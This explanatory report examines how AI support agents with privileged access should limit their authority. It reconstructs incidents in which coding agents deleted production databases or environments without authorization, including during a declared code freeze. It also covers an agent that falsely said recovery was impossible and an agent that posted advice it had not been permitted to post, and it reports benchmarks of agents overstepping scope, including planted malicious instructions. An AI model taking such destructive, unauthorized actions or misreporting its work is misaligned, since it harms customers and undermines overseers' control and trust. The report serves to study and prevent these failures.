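# How an AI support agent with privileged access to customer systems should limit its authority

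## What can an AI support agent do, and whose authority does it use?

An AI support agent is a software system built around a large language model that takes technical support requests and acts on them. It can reset an employee's password, for example, whereas a chatbot only explains how to do it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from the company that develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the job is finished or it needs a person. The agent also includes a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), the tools the model can call, and the environment it runs in. A tool might be a command that restarts a service, and the environment determines whether that command reaches one laptop or a company's whole network.

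To repair things, an AI support agent needs privileged access, the technical ability to change settings, data or access rights that ordinary users cannot. Human administrators have always had this kind of access.

### What the agents do today

The IT help desk is the most familiar setting. In February 2026 ServiceNow, which sells support-desk software, launched an agent that handles password resets, software access and network troubleshooting from start to finish, and escalates cases that need a person. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent helped a worker who could not log in to a virtual private network, the encrypted route into a company's systems. By May the agent was available to customers, according to Channel Post MEA's *ServiceNow Launches New AI Specialists to Power Its Autonomous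 Workforce*. ServiceNow reports that its AI workforce handles over 90% of its own employees' IT requests, and that the new agent works 99% faster than people do on the same cases. ServiceNow's figures measure volume and speed, but not how often the agent changed something that nobody had asked it to change.

Amazon has published more detail about a smaller system. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs on the user's own computer. It first collects evidence with diagnostic tools that check things such as disk usage, pending security updates and network status. It then searches support articles and old cases, and carries out a repair such as restarting a service or changing a configuration. A rule engine outside the model sorts each command that would change something into one of three tiers: low-risk commands run automatically, moderate-risk ones need the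 user's consent after a plain explanation, and the engine blocks the rest. In a ten-week pilot on 100 Windows machines, the agent took a median of 36.5 seconds to reach a diagnosis. The headline result, that users could resolve 82% of cases without human support, is an automated estimate from the 60 of 153 sessions that resembled past cases. In the same automated scoring, root-cause accuracy was the lowest of five quality measures, at 7.1 out of 10, a weakness that matters because the agent bases its repairs on its diagnoses.

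A mistake in network operations can affect many people, since one device can serve hundreds. Cisco's *From Signal to Action* presents agents that watch a network continuously and start work without a prompt. If twenty wireless access points reboot at the same moment, the agent compares the timestamps with those of the upstream switch, traces the problem to that switch, and drafts a fix. It can first test riskier changes, such as a new security policy, on a simulated copy of the network. Fixes of a pre-approved type go ahead, and others wait for a human operator. Cisco also describes a possible failure, in which an agent diagnoses a network loop that doesn't exist and recommends shutting down a port. The paper is a vendor's description of its own product, and some of the controls it describes, such as limits by type of action or time of day, were still to come.

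AI agents also provide account support to the general public. In March 2026, Meta announced the worldwide rollout of an assistant that can reset passwords, manage privacy settings and update profiles, at first within Facebook (Meta, 2026). The assistant had also begun helping people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

These jobs need quite different kinds of access:

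- **Reading logs and tickets** changes nothing, though logs can contain private data. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* belongs near this end of the range: *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a production agent that reads incident tickets, looks up the written procedure and posts a comment.
- **Changing a device's configuration** can affect everyone whose traffic passes through the device, often at once.
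- **Resetting credentials** changes who can get in. Whoever receives the new password also receives everything the account can reach.
- **Altering or deleting data** may be impossible to reverse.

One incident can involve several of these. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a case where a service slows down after a routine software release. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns the service, runs a few queries on logs and measurements, and proposes turning the new feature off. Up to that point, it has only read data. Turning the feature off is a write action, which in this example goes through policy checks and a limited trial, with triggers for reversing it.

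### Who is involved

The provider is the vendor, managed-service company or internal IT department that runs the support agent. The customer is the organisation or person whose systems the agent can reach. The requester is whoever asks for something, whether or not they are entitled to it. The agent's actions can also affect people outside the conversation, such as a nurse whose ward software stops working because the agent closed a network port for someone else.

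The interests of the provider, the customer and the requester usually overlap, but they can conflict. The provider gains from closing tickets quickly and cheaply. The customer wants problems fixed without breaking its security rules. The requester mostly wants to get back to work. In Amazon's pilot, eight users left written comments, and several asked for the agent to have wider permissions so that it could finish jobs by itself. That is a sensible request from a user, but the employer who owns the laptop might disagree. Ahuja and colleagues let users approve moderate-risk commands but not high-risk ones.

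When someone asks to recover an account, the person most affected may be the one the requester claims to be. In June 2026, hackers said they had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's assistant to change the email address on file, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*.

Sometimes no person makes the request. The agent in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* takes tickets from customers and from a monitoring system that raises alarms automatically. When an alarm opens a ticket at three in the morning, there is nobody to ask for permission, so any authority to act has to come from what the customer agreed to beforehand. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for what the agent does. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed "accountability gaps"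 among the risks when it and five other national agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026.

### Permission and authorization

Suppose a requester reports that last night's backup failed because the disk was full, and asks the agent to get backups running again. The agent's account can delete files on that disk, and the largest files there are last year's backups. Deleting one would free enough space for the job to run, and the ticket would close. But nobody has authorized the agent to delete a backup. The requester may not know the old backups exist, and the customer may be keeping them for an audit.

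Here, permission means what the systems technically let the agent do. Authorization means what someone entitled to decide has agreed the agent may do, and it is often much narrower. A request's scope is the set of actions and targets it authorizes. In the example, the agent has permission to delete the backup but isn't authorized to.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and the ways it is allowed to use them. They also distinguish two kinds of authorization. A grant passes part of a user's authority to the agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Neither carries over automatically from one step to the next. Permission to read a document may not include permission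 to send it to someone, so being allowed to read a customer's error log does not by itself allow a support agent to paste it into a public forum.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a woman who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages were promotions, and she lost nothing important. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure, because whether an agent exceeded its scope does not depend on what happened next. This distinction matters more on a customer's servers, where a customer who sees a good result cannot tell whether the agent judged well or was lucky.

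Some products build the distinction into their settings. For the Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells for keeping cloud services running, Microsoft's *User roles* separates what each user may do with the agent, whether the agent asks before acting, and what the agent can reach. In its example, an engineer types "Fix the config issue", and the agent drafts a plan but cannot carry it out. A manager with the administrator role reviews and approves the plan, and the agent then makes the change using its own identity. The manager's approval authorized the change without expanding the agent's technical reach, because the agent's identity already had the necessary access.

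### What agency law adds

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a codified statement of American common law on human agents, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides consent to the agent acting for the principal and remaining "subject to the principal's control". An agent has actual authority for an act when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. The agent must stay within that authority and follow lawful instructions from the principal and anyone the principal has designated. On a support desk, this would mean that the agent follows a requester's instructions only as far as the customer has authorized that requester to give them.

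No principal spells everything out, so the law also recognises implied authority. Desai and Riedl (2026) illustrate it in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* with an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 overnight courier when others cost $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, but the choice was probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency and the lack of other direction. By the same reasoning, a support agent asked to get backups running may read the error log and restart the failed job, but it has little reason to believe that the customer wants old backups destroyed.

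Under the Restatement, authority also ends when new circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, a customer's approval of a restart on a quiet evening may no longer hold once the accounts department has begun its year-end run.

Agency law does not apply directly to AI agents, because software cannot consent to a relationship and is not deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for much of the enforcement. It is also unclear who the principal is, since a support agent answers to both its provider and the customer. The most workable reading is probably that the provider may forbid actions on its own authority, but only the customer, or someone the customer has designated, can authorize a change to the customer's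 systems.

### Least privilege, blast radius and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule of giving a person or program only the permissions that the present job needs. It is easier to apply to ordinary software than to an agent, because the developer of ordinary software knows in advance what the program is for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs to open one page and write in one box. If the next instruction is to summarise the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write on the page. The right permissions change with each request, and a person or program has to work them out from plain English.

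Current products give less precise control over permissions than that. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels, Reader and Privileged, which apply to whole groups of cloud resources. Even at the Reader level, which an owner might assume is read-only, the agent has a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings.

The blast radius of an action is everything it affects if it goes wrong. The same command can have a small or large blast radius depending on its target. Restarting a laptop interrupts one person, whereas restarting the switch in Cisco's example would cut off twenty access points and everyone connected through them. Least privilege limits the blast radius in advance, because an agent without access to the switch cannot restart it, whatever it concludes about the fault.

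A subtler problem is the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone without them leads into using them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Users there shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was allowed to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

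Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed that the user pass the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler would never use its own licence to write a user's output.

A support agent's account may be able to open the payroll database, and a junior employee who cannot open it may ask the agent to look something up. If the database checks only the agent's account, the employee gets the answer. Microsoft closes part of this gap. When the agent's own identity lacks a right, it can use a user's rights for a single operation, but only if an administrator approves. This doesn't help when the agent already has the right itself, and in that case the approval step has to catch the problem. Text that the agent reads can also mislead it. Zhou and Zhang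 point out that a retrieved document may supply facts for a decision without gaining any power to authorize one, and the same should apply to a log entry or a pasted email.

### Four decisions on any request

Before it changes anything, an agent in this position has four things to settle. In the backup case they come out as follows.

- **Is the action in scope?** Restarting the failed job plainly is. Deleting old backups is a different action on different data, even though it serves the same goal.
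- **Is the requester entitled to it?** Someone who may report a failed backup does not necessarily have any say over how long the company keeps its backups.
- **Should the agent ask first?** A question costs the requester some time, and it may have to go to somebody else, such as the person responsible for retention.
- **Can the action be undone?** The agent can stop a job that it has restarted. If it deletes the only copy of last year's data, the customer has no second backup from which to restore the first.

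## What happened when agents changed live systems on their own judgment?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, several AI agents did things to real systems similar to the hypothetical backup case in the previous section, with no attacker involved. Five incidents are well enough documented to reconstruct. In the first four, coding or infrastructure agents deleted live data or, in one disputed case, a live environment. In the fifth, at Meta, an engineer followed an agent's advice, but the agent itself changed nothing. None of them was a support agent, and most of the accounts come from people or companies with a stake in who gets blamed.

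### PocketOS: a token from an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

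The agent encountered a key or password that did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required an API token, a password for programs, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes.

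The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. The volume turned out to hold the live production database that customers depended on, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

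On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered everything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* reports that the recovery took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

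Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that its holder can do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to a single project and environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that the screens for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion. But these tokens limit where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that allows only domain changes. A production token created for managing domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

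Both sides agree that Railway lacked a check on deletions sent by programs. These took effect immediately, whereas a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since extended that delay to deletions sent by programs.

PocketOS was also lucky in what the agent deleted. Another Railway customer, who had accidentally wiped data from inside a database, later asked for the same recovery in a forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of event. A support agent that can edit a customer's records is more likely to wipe data inside a database than to delete a whole volume.

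### Replit and SaaStr: deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing a Replit AI agent that builds applications from descriptions in plain English. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the project's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

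The agent could do this because the development and live versions of the application shared one database. SaaStr had assumed they were separate. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still write to the database.

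When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" after some database queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. Fortune (2025) quotes it as calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

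SaaStr describes the false statement as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, so ignorance would explain the error just as well. The statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because someone who believes the data is gone may stop trying to recover it. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

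The Stack was sceptical of the story. It noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes, that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" was an overstatement for a quickly built test project. These objections are fair, and they mean the details of the freeze depend largely on Lemkin's account. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent in development had deleted production data, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

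Masad promised a refund and a post-mortem, and Replit began separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application uses the production database while the editor keeps using the development one. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that a planning mode amounts to a real freeze.

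### What an agent's confession is worth

Both agents wrote confessions, which helped make the incidents famous. The PocketOS agent said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing".

A confession of this kind is not evidence of why the agent acted. When someone asks a language model to explain an earlier action, the model generates an answer that fits the conversation so far, which by then includes the damage and an angry owner. Nothing guarantees that the answer describes the process that produced the command. People can also be wrong about their own motives, but investigators know much more about when to trust a human witness than about when to trust a model's explanation of its own actions.

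In the Replit conversation, the agent claimed that it had panicked and that rollback was impossible. Lemkin could check the second claim, which was false, but nobody can verify that the agent panicked. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though SaaStr says the project had taken nine days.

Outsiders can verify parts of the PocketOS confession. Railway confirms the deletion command, and Crane confirms that he never asked for it. The confession also quotes one of the agent's rules, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. But the agent deleted the volume by sending a web request to Railway, not by using Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The rule's purpose obviously covered this, but its literal wording did not. The remedy depends on whether the model ignores its rules, as the confession suggests at face value, or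 someone wrote this rule too narrowly. Perhaps both are true, and the confession isn't enough to tell.

Abdelwahab's explanation is also an outsider's guess: an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that interpretation can drift. A log of the files the agent opened and the commands it sent, along with whatever it wrote before acting, would be better evidence. Someone could also rerun the task several times with one detail changed, such as a clearer label on the production volume, and see whether the agent still deletes the volume.

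### Amazon's Kiro: two accounts of one outage

The third incident happened inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use was disrupted for 13 hours.

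Amazon published a rebuttal calling the event a brief interruption to a single service in one of 39 regions. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the disruption. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. In the rebuttal, Amazon did not address the reported decision to delete and recreate the environment.

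The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. Both can be true, since an agent that inherits an engineer's overly broad role also has too much access. The newspaper also reported that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to production.

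Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage correctly explains how the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. A human engineer might hold the same overly broad role for years without ever thinking of deleting a live environment to fix a fault, so the danger of a permission depends partly on how readily its holder will use it.

Both accounts omit facts that would help to judge Kiro, including the fault the engineers wanted to fix and how Amazon restored the service. Amazon states that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. Either someone had changed that setting or someone approved the deletion, and these would be different failures. The incident is therefore good evidence about access and review, both of which Amazon changed or blamed. It is weaker evidence about the agent's judgment, because the claims about that come from anonymous sources.

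The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### DataTalks.Club: an approved command with the wrong target

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the course platform on the night of 26 February 2026 and described how in a newsletter post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata, 2026).

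The incident involved Terraform, a tool that reads a written description of servers, networks and databases, then creates or removes them to match. It keeps a state file that lists what it has built. The command "terraform destroy" removes everything on that list, so it can be harmless or ruinous depending on which state file is in the folder.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website. Events then went as follows:

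1. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the existing infrastructure. He refused, because sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had recently changed computers and had left the state file on the old one. With no record of what existed, Terraform prepared to build everything again. The agent started doing so without waiting for him, since he was running it in a mode that skips permission prompts.
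3. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it. By then it had created some duplicates, and he told the agent to find and delete only those.
4. While the agent worked, he copied an archive from the old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
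5. The agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates and proposed "terraform destroy" as "cleaner and simpler". He let it run.

The command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic snapshots along with the database. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

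Grigorev blames himself. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls telling the agent that this was production, and that it must delete only the new resources and show him the list first. He also recalls agreeing to the final command, though in the post-mortem he wrote only that he did not stop it.

Unlike Crane and Lemkin, Grigorev owned the system, was watching, and went along with the destructive step. But he meant to approve the deletion of some duplicates. In the proposal he quotes, the agent explained why the command would be tidier but did not mention that the state file had changed. The reasoning would have been sound an hour earlier, when the file listed only the duplicates. A fresh list of what the command would delete would have included the production database, and Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, would probably have recognised it.

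He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's reach and tests every night that he can restore one.

### Meta: harm from advice alone

In March 2026 Meta found that things can also go wrong when the agent only diagnoses and recommends, and people make the changes. That arrangement is an obvious response to these four cases.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, drawing on The Information's original report, describes an incident that began when an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a response without permission. When an employee acted on the advice, large amounts of data became visible for more than two hours to engineers who had no right to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal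 scale.

According to Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, Meta has confirmed that the agent's guidance was faulty and that following it exposed company and user data to employees. Meta also told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". Both statements can be true if nobody misused the data they could see. The advice presumably concerned a change to access settings, but Meta's statements don't include its wording or the checks the engineer made before following it, so we can't tell how obvious the mistake was.

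The agent took only one action on its own, posting the answer without authorization. This was a small overstep and caused no exposure by itself. The exposure came from a person using their own legitimate access. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach".

Amazon had a similar case in the same month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Amazon acknowledges that one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say which incident this was.

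This case is also disputed. Roytburg reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Amazon maintains that no AI-written code was involved and that the underlying problem was a system that let one engineer's error spread too far. Even by Amazon's account, bad advice from an AI tool was one of the causes.

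Removing an agent's ability to make changes is still worthwhile, because it puts a person between a wrong conclusion and a live system. The protection depends on how well that person can tell good advice from bad. At Meta and Amazon, the people were professional engineers. People usually contact a support desk because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly equipped to notice when a confident instruction is wrong. The damage bad advice can do also depends on the access of whoever follows it, so an agent with no firewall permissions can still open a firewall by telling an administrator which rule to delete.

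### Which safeguards failed

The table separates the four kinds of failure.

| Incident | Agent's judgment | Access | Missing check | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume to fix a credential problem | Account-wide token in an unrelated file | Immediate deletion, with no confirmation | On the same volume; off-site copies existed |
| Replit and SaaStr | Deleted data during a freeze, then gave false information about recovery | One database for development and live use | A freeze that existed only in the chat | Rollback worked |
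| Kiro | By the Financial Times account, chose to delete and recreate | Role broader than expected | No second reviewer | Unknown |
| DataTalks.Club | Replaced the state file, then proposed a command that depended on it | Full control of live infrastructure | Permission prompts off; no fresh list of targets | Automatic snapshots lost with the database; AWS held a hidden copy |
| Meta | Posted unasked, and the advice was wrong | The engineer's own | No effective check on the advice | No help once people can see the data |

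In each of the first four cases, the agent had access to something its job did not require. This was the easiest failure for the owners and vendors to prevent without understanding the agent. For example, a staging-only token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent's reasons were.

These five incidents don't show that access matters more than judgment, however, because public incidents are mostly those in which several safeguards failed together. An agent that makes a bad decision but hits a permission error rarely makes the news, and neither does one that holds excessive access for a year and never misuses it. Public incidents also don't show how often such failures happen. Controlled tests are a better source for that.

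Owners' and agents' beliefs about recovery were also unreliable. Crane believed for days that his recent data might be gone, while Railway had copies. The Replit agent denied that a working rollback existed. Grigorev was sure he had a backup, found that he had none, and then got his data back from a copy he hadn't known about. All three owners recovered their data, but none of them knew beforehand how recovery would work.

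### What carries over to support

Some of these accidents are less likely with support agents than with coding agents. The coding agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could write and run almost any command. Many support agents work from a fixed list of tools, and a password-reset tool cannot delete a database. Amazon's VIGIL, described earlier, also puts a rule engine between the model and the machine. The accidents are most relevant to support agents with a command line, a cloud administrator's role or direct access to a database, which are the agents that handle difficult infrastructure tickets.

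Those agents routinely handle tickets about credential mismatches, resources that can't be deleted, and services that might work again if someone removed them and set them up afresh. Support staff often fix things by deleting and recreating them, which is sensible for a printer connection. The same habit applied to a database or a live environment produced the reported Kiro outage, so an agent has to know what is stored in a resource before it proposes recreating it.

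A support agent is in a worse position in another respect, because an office worker approving a repair would not know what changes to expect. Grigorev knew his infrastructure well enough to be alarmed when Terraform listed a hundred new resources instead of five or six.

Stray credentials are a particular concern because support agents read tickets, logs and configuration files, and people leave passwords and tokens in all of them. If an agent tries a credential and it works, that shows the system permits the action, but the customer may have put the credential there only for a limited purpose, such as changing a domain name.

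## How often do agents go beyond what they were asked to do?

In 2026 several research groups tried to measure how often agents exceed their instructions. They gave agents ordinary jobs in sealed test environments, left them free to overstep, and counted the runs in which they did. Agents overstepped in under 1% of runs in some studies and more than a quarter in others. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the groups counted as overstepping and how they chose tasks.

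### AuthorizationBench

The broadest of these tests is AuthorizationBench (October 2026), by Zhang and colleagues, whose email-sorting agent appeared in the first section. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and wrote an authorization contract for each. A contract has three parts:

- **The instruction** is the request, in the user's own plain language.
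- **The completion criteria** describe what would count as having done the job.
- **The out-of-authorization actions** are the specific things the agent did in the original case that the request did not cover.

In one case close to support work, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues judge completion and authorization separately, so they count this run as both a success and an overstep.

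They expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing one feature at a time, such as the setting or the stakes. In every task, the agent could finish the job properly, but no access control blocked the forbidden action. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered a warning. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted each task at low and high reasoning effort in three different harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. An AI judge scored the runs. A person independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the judge's authorization verdict on 97.

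Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness (10.5%) and highest for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness (26.6%). The two models completed similar shares of their tasks, 95.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 94.8% for GLM 5.3, yet GLM 5.3 overstepped about one and a half times as often. A provider therefore can't tell whether a model stays in scope from how many tickets it resolves.

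Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what the user authorized. That claim is too strong for everyday work, because every task derives from a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, and the researchers built some pressure to overstep into each one. The benchmark also undercounts overstepping. The judge looked only for the actions listed in the contract, so an agent that overstepped in some other way was scored as if it had not. The 19.2% rate is more useful for comparing models and conditions than for predicting what will happen on a support desk, which is not among the benchmark's ten domains.

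More reasoning did not reduce the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. Higher stakes did not clearly reduce the rate either. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the overstep would do direct harm, such as losing data or exposing private records, the rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a gap that could be chance.

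Agents also overstepped more under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 matched pairs, the rate was 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction or a forged approval in the agent's materials, and 23.5% when the pressure was innocent. The innocent kinds will sound familiar to anyone who has worked in IT:

- The proper route takes more steps than a shortcut that happens to work.
- The documentation describes an older version of the system.
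- An urgent-looking problem sits right beside the one in the request.
- An old instruction still seems to apply, although circumstances have changed.

A likely explanation is that developers have trained models to distrust planted instructions, whereas a tedious procedure doesn't look like an attack. The malicious cases all used planted text and didn't include a live impostor who argues back, a case that other benchmarks test.

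### Does asking the user help?

In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they asked the user a question before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% when they didn't ask. The gap remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. It is still only a correlation, because the agents decided when to ask. The boundary may have been easier to notice in the runs where they asked, and whatever made an agent ask may also have made it careful.

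In 313 runs, an agent both overstepped and consulted the user. In 214 of them (68%), the agent asked its first question only after its first unauthorized action. An agent that deletes some files and then asks whether to delete the rest has asked too late for the files already deleted. Agents asked first and overstepped afterwards in only 99 runs. This suggests that asking early may help, but to show that it does, Zhang and colleagues would need to make agents ask in some runs and not in others.

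The simulated user was also easier to deal with than a real one. It always replied, refused anything outside the contract and never changed its mind. A person with a support ticket might agree to something outside the contract to get the ticket closed.

### Coding agents that tidy too much

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more narrowly whether coding agents take unrequested actions during harmless tasks. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, named ".env.old", looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

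The benchmark has 500 scenarios of this kind, each with traps that a fixed set of rules can detect from logs and from the files left behind. Before admitting a scenario, the researchers ran three scripted behaviours through it, one cautious, one moderate and one reckless, and kept it only if the reckless script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. They then made about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. Three models ran in all four products, with these overstepping rates:

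| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the products handle permission. OpenHands stops to ask whether it should continue, while the other three mostly carry on. This caution did not obviously reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and the others between 69.9% and 73.5%. However, the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out, which makes it look somewhat better.

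In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands agents overstepped in 18.1% of runs, only slightly less often than agents on the other two harnesses (19.7% and 19.6%). OpenHands is therefore not simply the safe choice. Its advantage probably depends on the kind of task and on whether the people who set it up left its pauses in place.

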